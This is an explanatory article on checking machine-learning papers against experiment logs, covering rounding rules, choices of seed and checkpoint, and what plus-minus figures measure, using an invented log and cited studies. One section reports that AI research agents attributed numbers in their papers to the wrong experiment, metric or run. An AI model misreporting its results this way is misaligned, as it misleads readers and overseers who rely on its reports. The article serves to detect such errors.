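# Matching reported machine-learning results to experiment logs when the reporting convention is unclear

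## The records an auditor has and the match being tested

Machine-learning papers report most of their results as short numbers in tables, such as an accuracy, an error rate or a gain over an older method. The programs that produce these results also write logs of scores, settings and times, so anyone with both the paper and the logs can compare them. Researchers have begun to do this for papers by AI research agents (programs that run experiments and write up the results), and the arithmetic is the same for papers by people. The comparison is harder than it sounds because authors often average, select, subtract or round before they print a number, and don't always say which they did.

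Suppose a table cell reads 72.0 under the heading "test accuracy (%)". An auditor who searches the log for 72.0 finds nothing, because the log stores accuracy as a fraction. A search for 0.720 finds one match, the score of one of five runs. The average of the five runs is also 0.720. The cell could therefore report either the single run or the average, and a reader would judge a method that scored 72.0 once differently from one that scored 72.0 on average.

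### What a log contains

A run is one execution of a training or evaluation program with fixed settings. Training involves random choices, such as the model's starting values and the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes them. Runs that differ only in the seed show how much a score varies by chance. But PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a page in the manual of a widely used machine-learning library, warns that identical seeds may give different results on a different release, platform or type of processor. An auditor who reruns seed 5 may get something other than 0.720, so the original log is usually better evidence of what the authors saw.

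During a run, the program periodically saves the model's state as a checkpoint. Researchers can score each checkpoint separately, so a single run may have dozens of accuracies. They also score on different sets of data. They use training data to fit the model, use validation data to compare settings and choose a checkpoint, and set test data aside for the final score.

Common logging tools record similar data. MLflow, an open-source tracker, stores each run's metrics, parameters, start and end times, and output files such as model weights. According to Databricks' *Run*, each metric record in the data company's hosted version of MLflow has a name, a value, a timestamp and a step number, which marks the point in training. The step defaults to zero, so if a program omits it, the log doesn't directly show which checkpoint produced which score. For TensorBoard, a viewer for training curves, PyTorch's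 *torch.utils.tensorboard* (2019) lists a tag, a value, a step and a clock time. The programmer chooses the text of the tag, such as "Accuracy/test", and it may be the only thing that distinguishes a test score from a training score.

What an auditor sees also depends on how they open the log. A standard query for a run on Databricks returns only the latest value of each metric, or the highest one if several share the latest timestamp. The full history takes a separate request. Weights & Biases (W&B) keeps one summary value per metric, which is the last value logged unless users switch it to the minimum, maximum, mean or best. W&B notes that some users set the summary by hand to the best accuracy. The table of runs shows this summary, while the line plots show all the logged values. An auditor who exports only the table may not know whether they have the final score or the highest one.

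### An invented log

The log below is invented, and its numbers are simple enough that a reader can check every calculation by hand. It gives the test accuracy of a new method and of the baseline method it is compared with.

| Test accuracy | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method, final checkpoint | 0.712 | 0.728 | 0.704 | 0.736 | 0.720 |
| Method, checkpoint chosen on validation data | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.709 | 0.741 | 0.727 |
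| Method, checkpoint with the best test score | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.719 | 0.748 | 0.733 |
| Baseline, final checkpoint | 0.631 | 0.648 | 0.636 | 0.652 | 0.633 |

The three rows for the method come from the same five runs. Seed 1 ended training at 0.712, scored 0.718 at the checkpoint with the best validation score, and peaked at 0.724 on the test data. The log contains no averages, so the auditor has to compute them. The five final scores add up to 3.600, which gives a mean of 0.720.

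A claim is one number in a paper together with what the authors say it measures. The reporting convention is the rule that turns logged values into the printed number, such as "mean over seeds at the final checkpoint". A candidate value is the number that a convention yields from a given log. An audit compares claims with candidate values, the simplest of which are the logged entries themselves.

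### When a number matches

A candidate value, converted to percent if necessary, matches a claim when the two differ by at most half a unit in the claim's last printed decimal place. A claim of 72.0 is printed to the nearest 0.1, so it matches any value from 71.95 to 72.05. A candidate of 0.7204 converts to 72.04 and matches, but 0.7206 converts to 72.06 and does not.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, write the same rule as a formula, for a program that checks agent-written papers against the agents' own result files:

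|λu − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

v is the printed number, d is its number of decimals and u is the logged value. The factor λ can be 1 or 100 if the claim is a percentage, and is 1 otherwise. The test also loosens the bound by one part in a billion, because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly and a difference of exactly half a unit could otherwise fall outside the bound.

The number of printed decimals can greatly change how many logged scores match a cell. The printed 72.0 matches only one of the method's fifteen logged scores. If the cell read 72, it would stand for anything from 71.5 to 72.5, and four scores would match (0.720, 0.718, 0.724 and 0.719).

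A reported score may be truncated instead of rounded, meaning that the extra digits are cut off. A truncated 72.0 stands for values from 72.0 up to, but not including, 72.1. Truncation turns 72.08 into 72.0 and 71.96 into 71.9, whereas rounding gives 72.1 and 72.0. Software also differs in how it rounds ties, which is a smaller problem. Excel rounds an exact 72.05 away from zero, to 72.1, while the programming languages R and Python round exact ties to the even digit, here 72.0. R and Python can also disagree with each other because they handle inexact fractions differently. For example, R rounds 1.05 to 1.0 and Python rounds it to 1.1.

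roundwork's *Rounding options*, the guide to an R package for consistency tests on published numbers, recommends accepting both outcomes of a tie, and warns that assuming one particular procedure without evidence can produce errors in either direction. The package also has a setting that admits every procedure, truncation included. The price is a window twice as wide, from 71.9 to 72.1 for this cell. It seems better to start from ordinary rounding and to allow truncation only where something points to it, such as other cells in the same table that rounding cannot explain.

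### Three questions about one number

An auditor can check three things about a reported accuracy: whether any calculation on the log produces it, whether that calculation is the one the paper describes, and whether it was sound to report. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 73.3 for its method, and this matches the mean over seeds at the checkpoint with the best test score. If the paper describes the number as the "mean of five seeds at the end of training", the description is wrong, because that mean is 72.0. Even if the paper describes the calculation accurately, 73.3 is probably too high as an estimate of accuracy on new data, because the checkpoint was chosen using the test data.

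Audits often merge the questions of whether some calculation on the logs produces the reported number, whether the paper's description fits that calculation, and whether the experimental method is sound. A verdict of "the number checks out" may answer only the first, which is all the matching rule can settle. To answer the second, the auditor has to read the paper closely, and the third requires a judgement about the method.

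An auditor who only searches the log for the printed value can reject correct numbers and accept false ones. The mean at the validation-chosen checkpoint is 72.6, but no entry in the log equals 0.726. The method's lead of 8.0 percentage points over the baseline is not in the log either. A made-up 73.5 would pass the check, because seed 2 scored 0.735 at its validation-chosen checkpoint. The value 0.741 occurs twice, for two different seeds and two ways of choosing the checkpoint, so finding it in the log is weak evidence for a claim of 74.1.

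Real papers show the same pattern. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims by hand, from 18 submissions to a benchmark in which AI agents attempt open research problems. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files, but as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. A plain lookup accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. In one paper, an agent reported 0.1000 as the result of an encoder. That value matched 24 entries in its files, and the entry whose label fitted best was a configuration setting. Another agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and its files contained 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", which the annotators accepted as the source. The two cases differed only in the labels around the numbers. The four-in-five share comes from a single benchmark, and there is no particular reason to expect the same share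 in papers that people write.

Two details of that study apply to any audit. Alfaqeeh and colleagues noticed partway through that their program was indexing the agents' own rendered papers as evidence, so a claim could match itself. They removed these files and kept only machine-written results. They also don't count a value as fabricated just because it was not found, since an agent may have computed it and never saved it.

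### Logs as part of peer review

An auditor needs the experiment logs, which conference reviewers do not normally get. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, propose giving reviewers the logs. They argue that public code, a more ambitious remedy, has failed. By their count, only about 40 to 50% of papers at five large machine-learning and computer-vision conferences come with code, and reviewers hardly look at it. Of 74 submissions that they handled as area chairs (the organisers who oversee reviewers), 16 included code, and two of the 48 reviews of those 16 mentioned it.

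They argue that logs are easier to share because most authors already keep them and they rarely raise privacy or licensing problems. Authors would submit logs with the paper for every experiment behind a main claim. Logs for ablations, which remove one component at a time, would be optional. Each log would identify the table line it supports and give the dataset size, processor use, number of model parameters and estimated computation. Training logs would also record the settings and loss curve, and validation logs would record the final scores, including those in the paper.

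Reviewers would then check that the training process and the scores agree with the paper, and that training converged. They would also look for bad practice, such as a cherry-picked checkpoint or more training data than the authors reported. Extra data can show up as a number of epochs that does not fit the batch size and iteration count. The conference would publish a rating for each accepted paper: consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent or, if the authors supplied nothing, unavailable.

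Once conferences had adopted log checks, reviewers would also rerun the authors' evaluation script on saved predictions. Five experienced reviewers who tried this took about 5 minutes on average with a short script and between 45 minutes and an hour with a longer one. The trial measured only time, so it is unknown how many errors reviewers would catch.

Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that such a check does not rule out data leakage, where test data slip into training, or manipulation of the dataset. It can also miss "lookup cheating", where a program recovers the right answers from the identifiers of the test examples. A "consistent" rating would not certify that the training pipeline is correct or that the outputs are authentic. Authors who forge results can also forge logs, and AI makes that easy. Hicsonmez and colleagues hope that the requirement would catch careless errors, and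 that a forged log, once discovered, would be hard to explain as carelessness.

The list of required log fields also omits the reporting convention. A reviewer with the invented log and a table cell reading 72.6 would have to guess that the number is an average over seeds at the checkpoint chosen on validation data. A reviewer who guessed wrong might rate an honest paper inconsistent. The evaluation script would help only if it included the averaging.

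Existing practice falls short of the proposal. In 2026, CVPR, one of the five conferences, let authors upload anonymised W&B logs, but only for a study of computing costs. A separate committee handles the data and does not share them with reviewers.

In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) consider any author-supplied log too weak as evidence, because the author decides what to log, which runs to share and whether to edit the file first. They want an independent service to sign a record of each run as it happens, so that anyone can detect a later change. They call this property nonrepudiation and distinguish it from reproducibility (whether someone else can rerun the experiment) and provenance (where the data and code came from).

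Keita and Homan's objection seems right against a determined forger, although they concede that runs carried out entirely outside the service would stay hidden. But signing does not remove the matching problem, because each signed session covers one run and they would catch altered numbers by comparing the paper with the signed record. For the invented log, the signed records would hold the indisputable values 0.718, 0.735, 0.709, 0.741 and 0.727. The 72.6 in the paper would match only their mean, which an auditor would have to think of calculating.

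## Mean or best seed, final or best checkpoint

The 72.6 in the invented example depends on which checkpoint the authors took from each run and how they combined the five scores. They could have reported the median or best seed instead of the mean.

### Nine calculations on one log

Picking a checkpoint gives one score per run, and combining the runs reduces those five scores to one. At the final checkpoint, the scores are 70.4, 71.2, 72.0, 72.8 and 73.6. Their mean and median are both 72.0, and the best seed scored 73.6. The same steps for the other two checkpoint rules give the rest of this table.

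| Checkpoint taken from each run | Mean | Median | Best seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.6 |
| Chosen on validation data | 72.6 | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| Best test score | 73.3 | 73.3 | 74.8 |

The nine calculations give seven different values, because the mean and the median agree in two of the rows. The lowest and highest values are 2.8 percentage points apart, although they come from the same five training runs. All seven are candidates for the reported value, but each additional candidate makes it more likely that a false number will match by chance.

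The mean column estimates the average result of training the method once more with a new seed. The median column gives the result of a typical run and hardly changes if one run fails badly. The best-seed column gives the result of one particular model, which is useful if that model is being released but much less informative about the method.

"Best seed" is also ambiguous. It usually means the seed with the highest test score, but authors may instead pick the seed with the highest validation score and report its test score. In the invented log, choosing by validation score could give any of a row's five scores.

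### Why the best seed rises with the number of seeds

The more runs someone trains, the more likely it is that at least one will be unusually good. If scores follow a normal distribution, a single run has about a 16% chance of scoring more than one standard deviation (SD, the spread of individual results around their mean) above the mean. The chance that at least one of five independent runs does so is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%, and for ten runs it is about 82%.

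The same reasoning gives the distribution of the best score. If F(x) is the probability that one run scores x or less, the best of n runs scores x or less with probability F(x)ⁿ. For any x that a run can exceed, this probability shrinks as n grows, so the best score tends to rise. For normally distributed scores, the expected maximum is about 1.16 SDs above the mean with five runs and 1.54 SDs with ten. The last column below applies this to the method's final checkpoints, which have a mean of 72.0 and an SD of 1.26 percentage points.

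| Number of seeds | Expected best, in SDs above the mean | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 73.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 73.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 74.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.2 |

The best seed in the log scored 73.6, close to the predicted 73.5. Five scores are too few to confirm that the distribution is normal, but they show the size of the effect. The method is no better in the last row of the table than in the first.

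A best-seed result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many seeds were run. If two teams train the same method, one with ten seeds and the other with three, the first team's best score will be about 0.9 points higher on average. Mixing conventions within one comparison is worse. The method's lead over the baseline is 8.0 points between means, 8.4 between best seeds, and 9.6 between the method's best seed and the baseline's mean.

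In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) Is All You Need*, Picard (2021) scanned up to 10,000 seeds for image-recognition models. The spread between seeds was fairly small, but it was easy to find one that did much better or much worse than average. Few researchers would search 10,000 seeds on purpose, but someone who keeps rerunning a program while fixing small things, and stops at a good result, is doing a milder version of the same search and may not think of it as choosing a seed.

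### Choosing a checkpoint on test or validation data

A similar effect occurs within a single run. A checkpoint's test score is its true accuracy (what it would score on unlimited new data) plus an error from the finite test set. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score favours those with positive error, so the reported score is too high on average.

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 72.0% and the test set has 1,000 examples. The chance error in each score has a standard deviation of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the ten errors were independent, the best score would average 74.2%, which is 2.2 points above the true accuracy. Real checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, often much smaller. It disappears only if the checkpoints' errors are identical or one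 checkpoint is so much better than the rest that chance can't change which one is chosen.

Because the validation and test sets contain different examples, a checkpoint that scored well on validation by luck is not especially likely to be lucky on the test set too. Its test score is therefore still a fair estimate of its accuracy, while the validation score used to select it is inflated. A paper that chooses a checkpoint on validation data should report the test score, and an auditor should be wary if the printed number matches the validation score instead. The test score is also only fair if it plays no part in choosing the selection rule. Researchers who try twenty rules and keep the one with the best test result have selected on test data again.

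In the invented log, choosing checkpoints on validation data raises the mean from 72.0 to 72.6. This 0.6-point gain may be real, since a model can get worse late in training. Choosing on test data adds another 0.7 points. Some of that could also come from better checkpoints that selection on validation data missed, but separating this from luck would take scores for the chosen checkpoints on fresh data, which the log doesn't include.

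In adversarial training, a model learns from inputs altered to fool it. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that accuracy on such inputs often peaks partway through training and then declines. Stopping the standard method early matched the gains of almost all the newer algorithms of the time. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's final checkpoint could therefore credit an algorithm with an improvement that came from stopping earlier.

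### Averages over the last checkpoints

Some researchers average the scores of the last k checkpoints instead of choosing one. Suppose the last five test accuracies of seed 5 in the invented log were 0.733, 0.724, 0.727, 0.716 and 0.720. The final checkpoint gives 72.0, the average of the last three gives 72.1, and the average of the last five gives 72.4. Averaging smooths out the jumps between neighbouring checkpoints and does not favour checkpoints that scored well by chance, as long as the researchers fixed k before looking at the test scores. Trying several values of k and keeping the best reintroduces a little of the selection effect.

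An auditor should distinguish averaging the scores of the last checkpoints from averaging their weights, which is a common training technique. Averaging the weights produces a new model, whose accuracy generally differs from the average of the checkpoints' accuracies. Its accuracy can't be calculated from their logged scores, so it must come from a separate evaluation, which should have its own entry in the log.

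### Averaging before or after choosing

So far, a checkpoint has been chosen separately for each run before any averaging across seeds. Authors can instead average the runs' scores at each point in training, then pick the best point on the average curve. The table below gives invented test scores, consistent with the original log, for seeds 1 and 4 over the last four epochs (passes through the training data).

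| Test accuracy | Epoch 7 | Epoch 8 | Epoch 9 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.724 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.712 |
| Seed 4 | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
| Average | 0.727 | 0.731 | 0.7295 | 0.724 |

The accuracy curve averaged over seeds 1 and 4 peaks at 73.1% at epoch 8. Seed 1 peaks at 72.4% at epoch 7 and seed 4 at 74.8% at epoch 8, so the average of their individual peaks is 73.6%. Authors could describe either average as "the best accuracy averaged over two seeds".

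The highest point on the average curve can never exceed the average of the individual peaks, because at any epoch each run scores at most its own maximum. The two are equal only if the same epoch is best for every run. Selecting on the average curve is also less affected by luck, because all the runs must share one epoch, but it is still selection on test data if the curve is a test curve.

A well-known example comes from graph classification, the task of assigning whole graphs, such as molecules, to categories. The standard datasets are small, so researchers use ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into ten parts and train ten times, holding out a different part each time. In *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* (2019), Keyulu Xu, Weihua Hu and colleagues chose the single epoch with the highest accuracy averaged over the ten held-out parts and reported that average. An auditor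 who took each fold's best epoch from the same logs would normally get a higher number and might think the paper was wrong.

In that study, the reported accuracy came from the same held-out parts used to choose the epoch. Errica, Podda and colleagues (2020), in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, criticised such practices and re-evaluated several methods with separate data for selection and testing. On some datasets, baselines that ignored the graph's structure matched or outperformed the graph networks. The 2019 paper described its procedure, so an auditor who read it closely could still reproduce the number.

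### Measured effects of the seed

Even a mean over five seeds can mislead when runs vary enough. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained one reinforcement learning algorithm ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

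Recent studies find that the seed has a large effect when language models are fine-tuned (trained further on new data). Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks and built five more training sets trying to explain small differences in accuracy between training recipes. They then retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which determined the initial values of the added weights and the order of the data. The test questions stayed the same, and the model always gave its most probable answer.

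The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any measured effect of data or recipe. The mean is 73.8, the median 76.2 and the best 76.4, so two accurate reports of these runs could differ by 2.6 points even with the same choice of checkpoint. The run that scored 68.7 also did much worse on logic questions (35.6, against 54.0 and 56.2 for the others) and left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, against 3% and 10%.

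Kirouane and Petrocheilos note that this looks more like an occasional failure than an even scatter, with about one run in three scoring low. Three runs are too few to estimate the failure rate. But if the pattern is real, a normal distribution will describe the scores poorly, because the best seed will barely exceed the median while the mean falls well below both.

They also calculate how many seeds a fair comparison would need. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two recipes, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each recipe needs roughly

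n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

seeds, where σ is the SD between seeds. With their SD of 4.4 points, the largest effect they had seen, 6.3 points, would require about 11 seeds per recipe, and one of 3.2 points about 40. They could afford neither. The invented log has a much smaller SD, and detecting a one-point difference would still take 34 seeds per method.

The usual error bar for a benchmark describes how much a score would change with a different sample of questions, not how much it varies between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put this error bar at ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 items. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

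Small benchmarks make both problems worse. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition often used to test reasoning models, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. The *State of AI Report 2025*, an annual review of the field, describes double-digit swings in AIME 2024 scores from changes in seeds, prompts, hardware and the settings for generating answers. Under standardised evaluation, many methods based on reinforcement learning fell 6–17% short of their reported results and showed no statistically significant gain over their baselines. Those drops can't all be attributed to seed selection, because the standardised tests changed other settings too.

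A different seed can also reverse a conclusion. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained on their own answers and counted the problems that each model gained and lost the ability to solve. For one training method, the ratio of losses to gains ranged from 0.55 (a net gain) to 1.53 (a net loss) depending on the seed. A single seed could have led them to conclude that this method damaged the model less than a rival did. They report that the extra seeds cost $282.

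Another of their experiments used reinforcement learning, and all three seeds collapsed, but at different times. The final checkpoint would make such a method look far worse than the best checkpoint would. Averaging the curves across seeds would also be misleading, because at some steps the mean would combine healthy and collapsed runs and represent neither.

Scoring the same checkpoint again may also change the result. Xu and colleagues tested the same untrained copy of their model twice on 200 mathematics problems, taking its most probable answer each time. Six problems went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong, a net drop of 1.5 percentage points. Most of these changes came from the way servers process requests in batches. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. When they drew 128 answers per problem and scored each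 problem by the share that were correct, only one problem changed status.

Researchers now have to consider the scoring as well as the training, which is the main change since the reinforcement-learning work of 2018. A log may contain two genuine accuracies for one checkpoint, and reporting the higher one is a small best-of-two selection. Training runs in some areas have also become too expensive to repeat with a proper set of seeds, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos found, so single-run results look more precise than they are.

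### Agents that report their best attempt

With AI research agents, selection can happen at two levels, and each raises the expected score. An agent may train many models during one attempt at a task and submit the best, and the people testing the agent may then report the best of several attempts.

The benchmark *InnoGym* (2025) states that it gives each agent three attempts at a task and reports the best score among the valid submissions. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 SDs above the mean. An agent that fails twice gets the score of its one valid submission, so it benefits less from the selection than an agent that succeeds all three times. The table does not directly show how many attempts failed, and an entry is blank only when all three did.

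Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger set of attempts. The company ran 18 models on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model by improving its optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. It made 153 attempts, some lasting eight days, with several seeds for each model. That is an average of 8.5 attempts per model. The best of eight or nine normally distributed results is expected to lie 1.4 to 1.5 SDs above the mean, so ranking models by their best attempt could favour a model that had more attempts. Repeated attempts also make it possible to report a mean and a spread.

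Selection matters especially when the question is whether an agent has discovered something. InnovationEval, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, asks whether agents can find a new machine-learning technique that performs as well as one from a recent human-written paper the agents have never seen. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gives an early answer of no. Owen and Bye (2026), in a summary with the same title, report that the best efforts of recent frontier models achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time.

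The 15% is a best result, so a typical effort presumably achieved less. Reporting the best result makes the agents look better, so it does not weaken the negative verdict here, but it would be a serious problem for a positive one. An agent with a large budget can run nearly identical versions of a method many times and submit the highest score. If the changes do nothing and the scores vary as much as in the invented log, the best of 20 runs will still score about 2.4 points above the average. The simplest check is to rerun the winning version with new seeds, because a lucky score will tend to fall back towards the mean.

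### What each convention leaves in the log

If the log is complete, most of these conventions leave a recognisable pattern in the values, the step numbers or both.

| Reporting convention | Pattern in the log |
|---|---|
| Mean over seeds | Usually no entry equals the claim, but one score from every seed averages to it |
| Median of an odd number of seeds | One entry equals the claim, with equally many seeds above and below |
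| Median of an even number of seeds | The claim lies halfway between the two middle scores |
| Best seed | One entry equals the claim, and no other seed beats it under the same checkpoint rule |
| Final checkpoint | The scores used carry the last step number of each run |
| Checkpoint chosen on validation data | Each test score comes from the step where that run's validation score was best |
| Checkpoint chosen on test data | Each score used is the highest test score of its run |
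| Average over the last k checkpoints | The last k scores of each run, averaged, give the claim |
| Best epoch of the average curve | The scores from all runs share one step, often before the last |

Several patterns can fit the same number. The 72.0 is a mean, seed 5's score, and the median at the final checkpoint. The 73.6 that came from averaging the peaks of seeds 1 and 4 is also seed 4's final score.

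The size of the test set sometimes shows whether a reported score is an average. On a 30-question test, one run that answers each question once can score 50.0 or 53.3 but nothing in between. A printed 51.1 must come from some kind of averaging, such as 46 correct answers out of 90 over three runs.

An auditor can't look for patterns in step numbers if the program never recorded them, and a table exported from W&B may lack the final scores. Missing runs are harder to detect. If the authors trained ten seeds and kept only the best one's log, the file looks the same as if they had trained one. Seeds numbered 1, 2, 4 and 9 could mean that runs were deleted, but people also choose seed numbers arbitrarily, so the auditor would have to ask the authors how many runs they trained.

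## What the number after the plus-minus sign measures

Authors who report a mean over seeds often add a measure of spread, as in 72.0 ± 1.1. The second number may describe how much individual runs differ, how uncertain their mean is, or how far a 95% interval extends on each side. Its meaning also depends on what the authors varied between results, which may be the training seed or only the test questions.

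### Five formulas for one set of scores

The method's five scores at the final checkpoint differ from their mean of 72.0 by −1.6, −0.8, 0, 0.8 and 1.6 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 6.40. The common measures of spread are calculated from this sum.

Dividing the sum by the number of results, n, and taking the square root gives the population SD. It is the exact spread of these five scores, but it tends to understate the spread of all the runs the authors could have made, because any set of scores lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. Dividing by n − 1 instead allows for this and gives the sample SD:

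population SD = √(6.40 / 5) = 1.13

sample SD = √(6.40 / 4) = 1.26

The standard error (SE) estimates the uncertainty of the mean. It equals the sample SD divided by √n, here 1.26 / √5 = 0.57. With 100 seeds and the same SD, the SE would fall to 0.13.

A 95% interval extends a fixed number of SEs on either side of the mean. The number is 1.96 if the authors use the normal distribution, which is strictly correct only when they know the true SD. They estimated it from five scores, so they should use the t distribution, which gives 2.78. The half-width is 1.11 points with the normal distribution and 1.57 with the t distribution. If scores are normally distributed, the 1.96 interval contains the true mean only about 88% of the time with five seeds and about 81% with three.

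The table gives each measure as a multiple of the sample SD.

| Measure | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 10 | Invented log (n = 5), points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample SD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Population SD | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| SE | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 95% half-width, normal | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| 95% half-width, t | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.72 | 1.57 |

### Why five seeds leave ± 1.1 ambiguous

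Rounded to one decimal place, the five values are 1.3, 1.1, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.6. A reported 72.0 ± 1.1 therefore matches both the population SD and the half-width of the normal 95% confidence interval.

This is not an accident of the invented scores. If s is the sample SD, the population SD is s√((n − 1)/n) and the normal half-width is 1.96s/√n. Dividing the second by the first cancels s and leaves

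1.96 / √(n − 1)

The ratio is 1 when n − 1 = 1.96², or n = 4.84. With five seeds it is 0.98, whatever the scores are. With four seeds it is 1.13, and with six it is 0.88.

Some authors round 1.96 up to 2 when computing a 95% confidence interval, which makes the half-width two standard errors (SEs). With five seeds, this exactly equals the population standard deviation (SD), which divides by n rather than n − 1, because 2s/√5 = s√(4/5), where s is the sample SD. Reporting more decimal places can't distinguish the two. With four seeds, two SEs exactly equal the sample SD.

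Confusing these two measures at n = 5 does a reader little harm, because their values are almost equal. Mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation is worse, because it understates the spread between runs by a factor of 2.2. An auditor who matches a reported value to the logs still can't tell which of the two nearly equal measures was used.

A second decimal would separate 1.13 from 1.11, and another row of the same table may also distinguish the two measures. At the checkpoint with the best test score, the population SD is 1.06 and the normal half-width (1.96 SEs) is 1.04, which round to 1.1 and 1.0. If the table reports 73.3 ± 1.1 for that checkpoint, the number after the ± isn't 1.96 SEs, though it could be two SEs.

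### Defaults in the software

Authors may not know which SD they have reported. The Python libraries NumPy and pandas both have a function called std, but by default NumPy's divides by n and pandas' divides by n − 1. The user can change the divisor in both with the ddof argument. With the default settings, the five final scores give 1.13 in NumPy and 1.26 in pandas. If a programmer converts a pandas column to a NumPy array before calling std, the result changes without a warning. Dividing NumPy's default SD by √5 gives an SE of 0.51 instead of 0.57, so an auditor may have to consider a sixth value.

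A list of installed software doesn't show what the number after the plus-minus sign measures. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues, 2026) lists both libraries in one environment. Its statement that it reports the sample SD is much more useful.

Unusual cells can reveal which SD formula a table uses. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training language models on problems they can't yet solve. One table gives the mean and SE over three seeds, except for a cell that reads 0.020 ± 0.000, where two of the three runs had crashed. With only one value, the sample SD is undefined because n − 1 is zero, whereas NumPy's default, the population formula, returns zero. An auditor might conclude that the whole table uses the population formula.

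Another cell in that table, 0.171 ± 0.171 from three seeds, suggests the opposite. These scores can't be negative, so under the population formula the SE of three scores can be at most 0.82 times their mean. Under the n − 1 formula, the SE can equal the mean, but only if two seeds scored zero and the third scored about 0.513. So the code probably divided by n − 1 and printed zero as a special case for the single run.

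When none of the standard formulas produces the printed number, the cause may be a coding mistake. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials, estimates the mean of 500 random draws, for which the true SE is 0.0894. The bootstrap, which redraws samples from the data with replacement, gives an SE of 0.0851. The jackknife, which recalculates the mean with part of the data left out each time, gives 0.0076, which the tutorial calls overconfident. A missing scale factor seems a likelier explanation, because the standard jackknife, which leaves out one draw at a time, gives exactly the sample SD divided by √n for a mean when correctly scaled.

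### What the authors varied

The formulas work on any list of results, so an auditor also has to know what varied between results. Deshmukh and colleagues trained three models on mathematics, each with a different training seed. The models scored 74.9, 31.1 and 68.8 on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The scores have a sample SD of 23.7 points and an SE of 13.7 points.

They also kept one trained model fixed and varied the sampling seed, which controls the random choices a model makes while writing an answer. The spread was typically ±0.6 points on large test sets. They estimate that the two kinds of variation differ by a factor of about 50. Two of their tables show the standard error over sampling seeds for a single trained model, and the rest show it over three training seeds. An appendix explains this, but a reader who looked only at the tables could easily mistake a precise measurement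 of one model for evidence that the training method is reliable.

Two runs with the same seed can still differ. *LODESTAR* (2026), a paper on choosing between answers from a language model, reports training a model twice on an identical file. Its average accuracy over five datasets was 53.43 the first time and 53.33 the second. Three runs with different seeds for grouping and ordering the training questions had an SD of 0.54 points. This suggests that the seed had a larger effect than chance differences in execution, although the estimate of those differences comes from only one rerun.

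A seed may control only part of the training. *D2R2* (2026) reports its main results, on predicting how cells respond to interventions, as the mean and sample SD over five seeds, with the data split held fixed. All five runs of the new method shared one component that was trained only once, so the SD leaves out any variation that retraining it would add.

Other error bars measure how much a result depends on which examples are in the test set. *MIRAGE-CAD* (2026), on generating design programs, uses one training run per condition. Its statistical comparisons cover variation between test samples, and it makes no claim about stability across training seeds. *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), on solar cells, defines ± as one SE from a bootstrap of the test set and reports variation between training seeds separately. The bootstrap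 resamples whole groups of related devices, such as all those from one publication, because devices in a group are not independent. An auditor who resampled individual devices from the same results would probably get a smaller SE.

Cheng (2026), in *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion*, uses small brackets for two different measures. For a model's average score on MATH500, 32.40 [1.17], the bracketed number is the standard deviation over eight sampling seeds. For the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts, 53.80 [2.24], it is the standard error from a bootstrap over problems. The captions define both, but neither measure includes variation between training runs.

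The kind of variation that matters depends on the claim. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) distinguishes a trained system that will be used unchanged from a method that others may train again on different data. Someone deploying a finished model can reasonably ignore variation across training seeds, but a paper that recommends a training method needs to include it.

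### Averages over several datasets

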